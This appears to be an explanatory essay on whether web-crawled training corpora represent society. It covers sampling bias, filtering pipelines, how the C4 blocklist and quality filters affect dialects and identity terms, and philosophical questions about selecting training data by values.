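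Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, reports a bolder defence from an anonymous reviewer of the paper, who argued that training sets have become so large that they are "not a sample at all, they are the entire data universe". If that were true, there would be no sampling error.

Rogers replies that web text would mirror society only if it included everything that people say and write. It does not, and Rogers hopes it never will, since collecting all speech would be unethical, illegal and impractical. Web text is instead a skewed sample, because people differ in their access to technology and in their power to defend their privacy and copyright, and because platforms such as Facebook keep huge volumes of speech to themselves. Anyone who uses such a sample should argue either that these biases do not matter for their purpose or that the benefits outweigh them.

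The reviewer's claim fails even for the public web. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the month's crawl holds 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (a host is roughly one site address). The map of links that Common Crawl published with it contains 288.6 million hosts, more than six times as many. Some of those may be dead or empty, but the crawl isn't a complete copy of the public web. It also isn't a random sample in which each page had a known chance of being included. Common Crawl publishes counts of pages, hosts and languages, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that these statistics describe the crawl without modelling what it samples.

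A narrower version of the claim does hold. For a study of what a particular model trained on, the training files are the whole population, so counting them involves no sampling. It is a mistake to assume that they also cover society completely.

The sampling argument also has limits. Bender and colleagues conclude that in American and British English, white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. This may be true, but their evidence is indirect. It concerns who writes online and who leaves, and they do not compare the share of such views in the text with their share among the public. That comparison is hard to make from existing audits because hate speech detectors are unreliable on web pages. Because the writers are unrepresentative, we can't safely assume that a corpus matches the population, but this alone doesn't show how large the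 mismatch is on a given opinion, and it doesn't always show the direction.

### What would a faithful mirror show?

Linguists who build corpora by hand found long ago that they first had to decide what a corpus should represent. The objections so far skip that decision and assume that a better sample would represent society accurately. *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (Biber, 1993) defines representativeness as the extent to which a sample includes the full range of variability in a population, so corpus builders must define the population before collecting anything. Biber also considered sampling language in proportion to how much of each kind people produce. By a rough estimate, such a corpus would be about 90 percent conversation, 3 percent letters and notes, and 7 percent everything else, including newspapers, fiction and academic writing. It would reflect daily life but be of little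 use for studying how scientific prose differs from a novel. Biber therefore preferred to sample each kind of text separately and make sure that every kind was present.

A web crawl falls far short of the proportional standard because it contains almost no everyday conversation. It does better by Biber's standard because it includes a very wide variety of written genres, though its builders never specified which ones to include.

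The British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British English completed in 1994, combined several principles for selecting material. Speech makes up only a tenth of it, mainly because recording and transcription are expensive. For everyday conversation, the compilers recruited volunteers of different ages, regions and social classes, who recorded their own talk. For published writing, they considered what people read as well as what people wrote, using bestseller lists and library lending figures. A novel with a million readers accounts for far more of what people read than one that sold 50 copies, although each counts as one book written.

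The web also looks different when measured by exposure instead of page count. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. The score approximates the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a domain, which serves as an estimate of exposure. Across all their crawls, the top tier of about 900 domains held 4.2 percent of pages but 30.2 percent of estimated exposure. The bottom tier, with nine-tenths of all domains, held 38.0 percent of pages and 21.3 percent of estimated exposure.

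Machine-written text was rarest in the top tier, at 11.6 percent of pages in August 2026. It was 13.2 percent in the second tier and no more than 27.5 percent in any other. Weighting the tiers by exposure instead of pages therefore gives at most

0.302 × 11.6 + 0.101 × 13.2 + 0.597 × 27.5 ≈ 21 percent,

compared with 24 percent when every page counts equally. Random clicking is a crude stand-in for reading, and the exposure shares are averages since 2019, so this is only a rough bound. Still, the typical page that someone lands on is less likely to be machine-written than the typical page in the crawl.

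### A town of 100 people

A hypothetical town of 100 people has one online forum with 100 posts, each expressing its writer's opinion. Ten residents write nine posts each, and six of them hold some opinion, X. Ten of the other 90 residents write one post each. Eighteen of those 90 hold X, including two of the ten who post.

The six prolific supporters of X write 6 × 9 = 54 posts and the other supporters write two in total, so X has 56 percent of the posts. But only 6 + 18 = 24 of the residents hold X. Now suppose residents open posts 1,000 times in total, and 300 of those times the post expresses X, perhaps because readers have tired of the same six people. Then X has 30 percent of the page views.

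Other ways of counting are just as defensible. Language models train on words, not posts, and if posts for X are twice as long as the rest, they make up 112 of every 156 words, or 72 percent of the text. Counting each poster once gives eight out of 20, or 40 percent.

| Measure | Share for X, percent |
|---|---|
| Words, if posts for X are twice as long | 72 |
| Posts | 56 |
| People who have posted | 40 |
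| Page views | 30 |
| Residents | 24 |

A developer could calculate the first three figures from the forum's files and the fourth from the server's records. Neither source is enough to calculate the last, because 80 residents have never posted, and 16 of them hold X. With a survey, the developer could estimate that figure and weight the posts so that X gets 24 percent. The weighted corpus would have the right proportion of opinions, but the words would still come from the 20 people who write. If the silent supporters of X hold it for different reasons, weighting won't add those reasons to the corpus.

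None of the five numbers distorts the others. A program that suggests the next words of a forum post should follow the text as it is, including the long posts. A mayor who wants to know what residents think needs the 24 percent, and a researcher studying what residents are exposed to needs the 30 percent. The choice is harder for an assistant that residents consult about X itself. If X is a claim about the safety of the town's water, a resident who asks presumably wants to know whether the water is safe, not how many neighbours believe the claim.

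## Is leaving the data alone a neutral choice?

Developers can't avoid these choices by training on whatever the crawler brings back. They have to turn the raw crawl into a corpus before a model can train on it, and almost every step of that process discards something.

### From a web page to a corpus

A crawler saves each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. The article comes mixed with menus, advertisements and readers' comments, so a program must first extract the text. One common program, jusText, examines each block's length, links and common words, and usually discards tables. Another, trafilatura, is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and a third, resiliparse, uses simpler and faster rules. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three on the same crawl and applied identical filters to the results. Only 39 percent of the pages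 that passed the filters did so under more than one program, although models trained on the three versions had similar scores on standard language tests. On about 27 percent of the websites they examined, a single program accounted for at least 60 percent of the surviving pages, so the choice of program partly determines which websites the training data comes from.

Next, a classifier estimates the language of each page. C4 includes a page only if its classifier gave at least a 99 percent probability that the page was English, while *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accepts anything above 50 percent. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) notes that even for English, such classifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties. A strict cut-off therefore probably removes more pages in those varieties.

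Mistaking a small language for its better-known neighbour is among the most frequent errors in web corpora, according to *CHALIS* (2026). Some sentences are correct in both languages, as with the Czech *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is also correct Slovak. For many small languages, most of the text available for training a language classifier is religious. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that the classifier GlotLID consequently favours religious pages when it sorts web text by language. A developer who relies on it could end up with a corpus that makes a language's speakers seem to write mostly about scripture.

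Li, Zhou and colleagues also give counts for the later steps. They started with twelve years of Common Crawl and finished with an English corpus of two trillion tokens.

| Stage | Documents left, billions |
|---|---|
| Before removing exact copies | 184.9 |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 |
| After blocking spam and adult websites | 39.1 |
| After rules on length, symbols and the like | 34.2 |
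| After quality scores from a model | 23.2 |

Removing exact copies had by far the largest effect. Few people would object to it, but it decides whether a press release carried by a thousand sites counts as one piece of discourse or a thousand. Leaving the copies in gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most copies, while removing them loses the record of how widely a text spread. The CuraWeb team later also removed pages that differ only in details, such as salary calculators for different states.

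The rules in the fourth row remove pages that show signs of being garbled or empty. With their traditional settings, they would have left only 12.7 billion documents. One rule discarded pages with an alphabetic share below 80 percent, which removed garbled text but also mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked what the old rules removed and considered the loss of technical pages a mistake, so they lowered that limit to 26 percent, dropped five other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. Someone who cared more about poetry or forum slang could have made the same check and written different exceptions.

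For the last row, GPT-4o rated half a million documents, and a much smaller model was trained to imitate its ratings. Documents had to pass separate thresholds for writing, coherence, completeness and safety to be kept. The first three concern how well a text is put together, but safety presumably depends on what it says or encourages. If so, this quality filter selects partly by values.

Finally, developers set the mixing weights and decide which documents to repeat. They often compare mixes by training small models and testing them, so the choice of tests is important. *Olmo 3* uses tests that give priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, which makes sense for a model that people will use for technical work. A developer who wanted a model for writing dialogue would need different tests and would probably arrive at a different mix.

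### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4 also excludes every page that contained a word from a list of forbidden words. The list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, where blocking too much does less harm than in a corpus.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

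The researchers also counted mentions of 22 kinds of identity. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" or "heterosexual". In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex relationships and marriage. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary discussion.

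To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, each matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages that the classifier labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English.

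These figures are less reliable than they look, because the classifier often mislabels web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English with a background in linguistics to read C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave 90 percent or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Song lyrics are also common among pages with this label. The 42 percent figure therefore describes pages whose vocabulary resembles certain tweets, and can't be used to estimate how much writing by African Americans the list removed. Some bias against the dialect is still likely, since the list includes a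 slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

Deas and colleagues count 447,032 pages labeled as African American English in the corpus without the blocklist, or 0.11 percent, and 280,604 with it, or 0.08 percent. The blocklist reduced an already small share, but most of the scarcity comes from earlier steps and from who writes on the web.

A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), includes the same list. It examined sentences from a 2024 crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The rates for all mentions must be lower, because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged. A second list, of racist and misogynist slurs, showed the opposite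 pattern, flagging 3.5 and 5.7 percent respectively. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that filters flagged. But the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this is not the filters' error rate in normal use.

### Which school newspapers scored as high quality

A quality filter can disadvantage some writers without using a list of words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for its model GPT-3. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. It gives a text a higher score the more it resembles the first group.

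The researchers needed similar texts from many places to see whose writing scores well, so they collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools with census and education data. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of an article added 9 points, and using a word such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

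For 968 of the schools, the researchers then estimated how the average score varied with each feature of the school and its area, holding the others constant. A one-point rise in the score went with any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students.

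Each of these effects is modest, but they tend to occur together. Take a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Compare it with a school of 250 students in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 15 percent have degrees and a home costs $100,000. With the study's coefficients, the predicted gap is

5.5 (location) + 2.7 (education) + 3.0 (home values) + 1.8 (school size) = 13 points.

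The model explains only 14 percent of the variation among schools, so plenty of small rural papers will score higher than large urban ones. It also leaves out the articles' topics. If students at richer schools write more about elections, part of the gap comes from topic rather than how they write.

There is little evidence that the filter picks out more reliable text, which would be one defense of using it. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. With so many articles, a large difference would have shown up, but a small one might be hidden because the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate stories. Scores also had little to do with the marks that examiners gave to essays by learners of English. The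 essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored especially well. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. The filter measures how closely a text resembles its reference texts, which is different from truth or literary merit.

### How developers filter now

Both of these tools are several years old. Newer filters often rely on language models to define quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, a language model rated pages for educational value and a classifier learned to predict the ratings. The classifier for another corpus, DCLM, selects text that resembles instructions and answers.

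Some of these filters are much stricter than the C4 blocklist. Deas and colleagues found the African American English label on 0.03 percent of FineWeb pages but only 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu pages, about a thirtieth of the share. A developer who wants textbook-like prose would expect a drop like this. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages labelled African American English and an equal number labelled White-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 gave the pages labelled African American English lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a formal reference text doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage. As with the blocklist figures, though, many of the pages labelled African American English may really be lists of search terms, which a good filter should score lower.

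Developers now also apply English standards of quality to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, had a language model translate about five million documents from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Then they kept the top 10 percent of pages in each language. For a language with few labelled examples of good writing, this takes much less work than building a filter from scratch. But criteria developed for English pages then determine which tenth of the Japanese pages a model trains on.

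The researchers tested for cultural bias. A model trained with their filter correctly answered 61.6 percent of the questions in a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.4 percent for one trained with a filter built from examples in many languages. When they trained their classifier on English text alone, the figure fell to 59.3 percent. They conclude that carrying the criteria over does not in itself introduce regional or cultural bias, as long as the English classifier and the language representations it uses are unbiased. Critics of quality filters would dispute that they are unbiased. A model can also correctly answer questions about a country's customs even if its training data contains little text written the way most people there write.

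Language models can also write the filtering instructions. *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which models fill four roles. The first looks for problems in a sample of documents, the second writes cleaning instructions, the third applies them, and the fourth scores the results from 1 to 10. Each new round starts from the best instructions so far. After 30 rounds for each of eight categories of academic text, the final instructions cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 on 18 tests, about four points more than one trained on the original text.

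People still chose the goal, even though nobody wrote those instructions by hand. Mi and colleagues limited the experiment to academic writing in mathematics, computer science, medicine and other sciences, and had a model judge quality on their scale. A loop like this finds better ways to meet a standard, but it doesn't justify choosing that standard over another. A developer who never reads the instructions may not notice what they remove.

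### How unequal losses add up

A small example shows how filters change the mix of speakers. Suppose that 10 percent of a crawl of 1,000 pages is in a dialect and the rest is in the majority variety. A filter keeps 90 percent of the majority pages and 60 percent of the dialect pages. Then 810 majority pages and 60 dialect pages remain, and the dialect's share is

60 / (810 + 60) = 6.9 percent.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Before filtering, there is one dialect page for every nine majority pages. The filter multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two survival rates, 0.60 / 0.90, or two thirds. That leaves 2 dialect pages for every 27 majority pages, so dialect pages are again 6.9 percent of the total. The filter's effect on this share depends only on the ratio, so a stricter filter that keeps 9 percent of majority pages and 6 percent of dialect pages leaves the same share.

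If three steps in a row each have this effect, the odds become 8 to 243 and the share falls to 3.2 percent. This assumes that each step has the same effect on the pages that survived the previous one. If the steps all tend to remove the same pages, the later ones reduce the dialect share less.

The C4 blocklist was about this uneven. Based on Dodge and colleagues' figures, it kept 58 percent of pages labelled African American English and 93.8 percent of those labelled White-aligned, a ratio of 0.62.

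A developer could bring the dialect in the example back to 10 percent by using each page that passed the filter one and a half times on average. But if the filter dropped mostly informal pages, the model would train on more of the dialect's formal writing and no more of its everyday use.

### Does it follow that developers should choose by values?

In Rogers's broad sense of the term, using whatever text is easiest to get is "also a choice, an act of curation". Models trained on that text then influence people, who read the models' output and learn which kinds of language the models handle well. Rogers concludes that curation is already happening and will continue, and that the only open question is how much thought to put into it.

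The claim that curation is unavoidable is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unfiltered crawl is free of human decisions. Someone chose where the crawler starts and how often it returns, and a developer who skips every filter has decided to accept the results, including copies and spam. But if all these decisions count as curation, the claim is true almost by definition. The term then covers both deleting placeholder text and deleting every page that contains the word "sex", and people can object to the second without objecting to the first.

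The argument also doesn't show what developers should aim for. A pollster can't interview everyone and has to decide whom to call, but that is no reason to call only people with admirable opinions. The pollster can choose people carefully and still aim only for an accurate sample.

A language model developer has the same option. In the dialect example, a developer who wants the corpus to represent the crawl will give the surviving dialect pages more weight. One who wants high test scores will do so only if it raises the scores. One who selects by values will read the pages for the attitudes they express, and may drop some dialect pages and some majority pages because of those attitudes. All three are curating, and all three need judgement. The first has to decide what the corpus should represent and the second has to pick the tests, but only the third has to judge whether the opinions in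 the text are good.

Rogers's position is more modest than the slogan "curation is inevitable" might suggest. Several of Rogers's reasons for curation, such as protecting private information and teaching models rare grammatical constructions, have little to do with the attitudes in a text. Rogers also accepts that some researchers will have good reasons to use convenience samples and others to build a corpus without racial prejudice, as long as they document whom and what the text represents. Rogers answers the objection that no single set of values is correct by saying that it counts against imposing one set on everyone, not against curation itself. These points support careful and open selection, but selection by values needs a further argument that some attitudes should carry less weight in training even when they are common and the text is well written.

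### Side effects that developers foresee

Choosing data for skill is harder to distinguish from choosing it by values once the developer knows a filter's side effects. The developer in the example might want only better test scores, but keep using the filter after learning that it removes 40 percent of the dialect pages.

The developer is now making a value judgement that the higher scores are worth the loss of dialect text. This still isn't selection by values in the narrow sense, because the filter doesn't drop pages for the attitudes they express. People commonly hold someone responsible for foreseen harm, though usually less than for intended harm. They also ask how large the benefit was and whether there was a less harmful way to get it.

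Developers can sometimes change the filtering rules to keep text that would otherwise be lost. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the usual rules were removing mathematics and wrote exceptions to protect it. Developers could try the same for a dialect, although it may be harder to recognise. Quite different corpora can also do equally well on the usual tests. When Li, Gardner and colleagues combined the pages that survived under each of their three extraction programs, they got up to 71 percent more tokens with no loss in average scores. They did not look at dialects, but if two corpora score equally well, a developer can't cite the scores as the reason for choosing the one with less dialect.

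One objection is that every filter has countless side effects, such as changing the share of recipes, poems and posts by teenagers. If each change counts as a choice of values, the phrase applies to every filter and is no longer useful. A reasonable limit would be to count only the effects that someone has measured and that the developer could reduce without unacceptable drawbacks. By that standard, the timing of the choice matters, because the makers of C4 did not have Dodge and colleagues' figures, while anyone who applies the same blocklist today can look them up.

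Another objection is that unequal survival rates don't prove that a filter is unfair. If the rejected dialect pages were mostly spam, the developer did little wrong, and giving extra weight to the surviving pages would be a mistake. If they were conversations and local news, the filter is discarding text the developer presumably wanted to keep. The survival rates are the same in both cases, so someone who knows the dialect has to read a sample of the rejected pages to find out which is true.

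## Can an audit show what a model ought to be trained on?

Even if someone has read the rejected pages and knows exactly what a filter removes, whether the developer should keep using the filter also depends on how much that text matters. David Hume described the general problem in 1740 in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that writers on morals start with statements about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to what ought to be. He also argued that anyone who examines a deliberate murder will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its wrongness.

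Philosophers now call the principle Hume's Law, although *Hume on practical reasoning* notes that the interpretation of the passage is controversial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states it, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must, trivial cases aside, have at least one evaluative premise, even if it is unstated. Someone can believe in moral facts and still accept that counting web pages won't establish them. Evidence still matters, because most moral arguments about training text also have factual premises, and those could be false.

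### Two arguments with the same gap

The usual argument for removing some kind of text, X, goes roughly like this:

| Step | What would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The corpus contains X. | An audit |
| 2. A model trained on X will tend to produce X. | Experiments that train models with and without X |
| 3. Producing X in this use harms people. | Evidence about the effects on people, and a moral view of what counts as harm |
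| 4. Developers should avoid causing avoidable harm. | Moral argument |
| So developers should remove X. | |

An audit supports only the first step. Luccioni and Viviano didn't think otherwise, and they called for research on how undesirable content affects models, on what happens when developers remove it before training, and on ways to keep a model's output acceptable whatever its training data.

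As that last item suggests, all four steps could be true and the conclusion still wrong, because the developer might be able to prevent the harm with fewer drawbacks by checking the model's output. Removal might also fail. Luccioni and Viviano mention that a model might combine several innocuous passages into something undesirable. The argument therefore needs another premise, that removing X would prevent enough of the harm with fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Experiments can show how much harm removal prevents, but deciding what counts as a drawback, and how large a drawback is acceptable, also takes moral judgement.

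The opposite argument is shorter:

1. The corpus shows how people talk.
2. A model trained on the corpus will talk in much the same way.
3. So the model should learn from the corpus.

The first step is doubtful for the reasons already given, and testing it would take both an audit and evidence about people who don't write on the web. The second needs experiments. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that a model in this use ought to talk as people do. People also repeat rumours and insult one another, and nobody infers from this alone that a model should do the same.

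*It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, 2024) identifies the same gap in research that measures bias by comparing a model with official statistics. One study they discuss compared models with Norwegian figures on men and women in each occupation. The models tended to treat evenly balanced occupations as mostly male, and the study concluded that they were biased. Yun and colleagues argue that calling the mismatch a bias assumes that the model ought to match the statistics, so they reject some researchers' view that such comparisons are free of value judgements. They describe the assumption as a strong normative position that treats reproducing the status quo as desirable.

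They are right that the comparison needs a normative premise, but it needn't be that one. A lexicographer can record a slur without approving of it. Someone who wants a model to follow common usage may think only that its users need an accurate record of that usage. Deery and Bailey (2022) argue in *The Bias Dilemma* that such a record can be ethically useful in itself.

Both arguments have the same gap, but one of the premises that would fill it is more controversial than the other. Nearly everyone agrees that developers should avoid harm they can easily avoid, while few people think every model should talk the way people do. This difference seems to favour removal, though people who accept step 4 can still disagree about whether a crude joke harms anyone and how much useful text is worth losing to prevent such harm.

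### Do words like "hate" only describe?

The audit's own step may be less purely factual than it has looked so far. Luccioni and Viviano called their approach purely descriptive, but they subtitled their paper an analysis of "undesirable content". They use the word for material that can generally be seen as inappropriate for a language model to produce in most situations. Taken literally, this is a claim about people's opinions, and a survey could check it. But "undesirable" also expresses disapproval, as do "hate speech" and "low quality".

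Philosophers use the label *thick*, which Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as "rude", "cruel" and "generous". A selfish act, for example, is bad in some way, but it must also involve putting oneself ahead of others. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate an act without describing it in much detail.

Thick concepts might offer a way across Hume's gap. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If rude acts are bad in a way, a description has led to an evaluation purely through the meanings of words. Someone could similarly argue that because a page degrades people for their religion, it is hateful and therefore bad in a way.

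The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common reply, which repeats the same steps with a word whose values many people reject. For example, an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way. Many people would accept the description but not the condemnation, without seeming to contradict themselves. The 2021 audit is a good test of this because it counted sexual material as well as hate. A reader can accept that 2.36 percent of pages contain a word from the sexual list and see nothing wrong with most of them.

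Foot's defenders can answer that a word still applies when someone refuses to use it. A dried plum is a prune even if someone won't call it one. But even if Foot is right, the argument shows only that something is "bad in a way". A hateful page can be bad and still be useful in training, for instance by helping a model recognise abuse.

Philosophers also dispute whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. Williams and Hilary Putnam thought they could not. Philosophers on their side often rely on an argument by John McDowell about an outsider who doesn't understand a community's moral outlook. The outsider might learn which acts the community has called lewd so far, but couldn't reliably tell which new ones it would call lewd. If so, no neutral description covers the same acts as the word "lewd".

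R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn held that what a word describes can be separated from the evaluation it carries. Blackburn argued that criticism depends on this separation. To object to men who find women "cute", a critic has to be able to identify the infantile, unthreatening manner the word describes and then deny that it deserves admiration. Critics of quality filters do the same when they agree that a page resembles Wikipedia but deny that this makes it better. Poibeau's *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* similarly argues that "good quality" in this field favours the language and perspectives of educated and affluent people.

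Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka also defend separation, but they can accept McDowell's point about the outsider. They argue that the meaning of a thick word can refer to features that make something good or bad without listing them. For example, "hateful" might mean roughly "attacks people for belonging to a group, and has further features that make such attacks bad". The descriptive and evaluative parts are distinct, but nobody can apply the word without a view about which further features make such attacks bad.

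For someone who labels web pages, the two camps differ less than they seem to. Williams's view and Elstein and Hurka's both imply that deciding whether a sarcastic post about a religion is hateful takes some moral judgement. A program can apply a rule such as "contains three or more of these terms" without moral judgement, but word lists make many mistakes, so it is unclear whether the rule measures hate.

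Choosing another word doesn't avoid the difficulty. Bortone and Pasta (2026), in *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*, describe the rise of "toxicity" online as a broader category that is easier to apply. But Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, finds that the industry defines toxic language by contrast with civil, healthy or rational language, and those terms are evaluative too.

Audit figures are still more than opinion. Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls an empirical claim "mixed" when one of its terms relies on a normative standard, as claims about health and well-being do. "Training on hateful pages makes a model more hateful" is a mixed claim. Alexandrova thinks science should keep such claims and develop principles for using them. Peters replies that scientists lose no knowledge by restating such claims as conditionals. For example, if a tweet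 counts as hateful when human annotators using a certain definition label it so, then 0.7 percent of the tweets in the *HateDay* sample were hateful.

The conditional is a purely factual claim, but anyone acting on the number must decide whether to accept its "if" clause. Alexandrova writes in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* (The Brains Blog) that such research is legitimate if scientists make their value judgements openly, include the relevant parties and attend to conflicts of values. An auditor can follow both philosophers by publishing the definition and explaining who chose it.

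### Choosing a detector and a threshold

Auditors make some of these judgements when they choose a detector. Different detectors find different kinds of hate, as they did in the 2021 audit, so an auditor who uses only one is deciding, perhaps unintentionally, which kinds get counted.

The choice of threshold can change an audit's finding, because auditors rarely know their detector's error rates well enough to correct for them. If they had settled on a definition and knew the error rates at each threshold, any usable threshold should lead to the same corrected estimate. Luccioni and Viviano's hate list flagged 18.95 percent of the pages most like Wikipedia and 17.19 percent of those least like it when one listed term was enough. When they required three terms, the figures were 6.19 and 8.26 percent. The threshold therefore determines whether the pages a quality filter would keep are found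 to have more or less hate than the ones it would drop.

When a developer uses the detector to remove pages, the threshold depends on values even if the detector's scores are perfectly reliable. Let p be the probability that a page is hateful, M the harm done by keeping a hateful page, and F the loss from removing a harmless one. Removing the page is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

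If keeping a hateful page is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, the developer should remove every page that is more than 10 percent likely to be hateful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent, and if losing a harmless page is three times as bad, it is 75 percent. An audit can help estimate how likely a page is to be hateful, but it can't determine how bad each mistake is. That depends partly on the results of experiments and partly on how much the developer cares about each kind of mistake.

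### Pictures of a chief executive

"Biased" is another word that both describes and evaluates. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that people who blame "biased data" often mean different problems that need different remedies. Two of the problems they distinguish matter most for training text.

Representation bias occurs when the data contain too little about some of the people or things a model will deal with, so the model does worse on them. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, is one example. About 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. A classifier trained on them was worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from India or Pakistan.

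Historical bias occurs when the world as it is, or was, conflicts with the values or objectives a model should carry. It can arise even if the sampling and measurement are perfect. In 2018, women ran 5 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether image results for "CEO" should reflect that number. They don't propose a different figure, but they think various stakeholders, including affected members of society, should judge what harm the results could do. They also report that Google had recently changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

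The two biases call for different kinds of criticism. Suppose a search for chief executives of Fortune 500 companies returns 100 pictures, two of which show women. Someone with no interest in equality can object that the correct number is five. Now suppose five show women and a critic wants 20. The critic can't appeal to accuracy, because 20 would be less accurate, and so needs another reason, usually a moral one, such as not reinforcing the idea that women don't run companies.

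This assumes everyone agrees on which population is meant. Someone who types "CEO" may mean anyone who runs a company, in any country, and the share of women among those people may well not be 5 percent. A critic who says so is complaining about accuracy. The age of the data matters for the same reason. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representative of Boston 30 years ago probably don't reflect its population today. Old text can therefore be inaccurate about the present as well as objectionable, and critics should say which fault they mean.

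The philosophers Rudolph, Shech and Tamir draw a similar distinction in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*. They follow Thomas Kelly in treating bias as a systematic departure from a norm, and they sort cases by the norm involved. A biased generalisation can violate the norm of accuracy by being false, or by being true but fragile. Suppose older people in the United States are generally bad with computers. That generalisation is a poor guide to Jan, an elderly person who has just moved there from Europe, where older people may be excellent with them.

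In another case, Bob leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. The generalisation is true and robust, but Rudolph and colleagues still regard this as unfair to Jan. Bob may also be making a factual mistake, since Jan could be tall or a very good player. But that mistake comes from applying an average to one person, and a better survey of women's heights wouldn't correct it.

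Even representation bias can raise moral questions. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), a revised version of their framework, adds the case of medical data on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5 percent are pregnant. A proportional sample still includes fewer pregnant patients than others, so a model trained on it will probably be less reliable for them.

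Suppose the model is right about 80 percent of pregnant patients and 98 percent of the others, or 97.1 percent overall. The developers add more data on pregnancy, which raises accuracy for pregnant patients to 90 percent but lowers it for the others to 97 percent. Overall accuracy falls to 96.65 percent. Many people would still prefer the second model on grounds of fairness, because they care how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Developers face the same choice if giving a small language more weight makes a model much better in that language and slightly worse in English.

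### What auditors can settle

Some claims about training text are entirely factual, so an auditor can refute them without any moral premise. If a company says its corpus represents the world's speakers in proportion, an auditor can disprove this by finding one language whose share of pages is far from its share of speakers. Proving that a corpus represents everyone would be far harder, because it might match the population by language but not by age, class or opinion.

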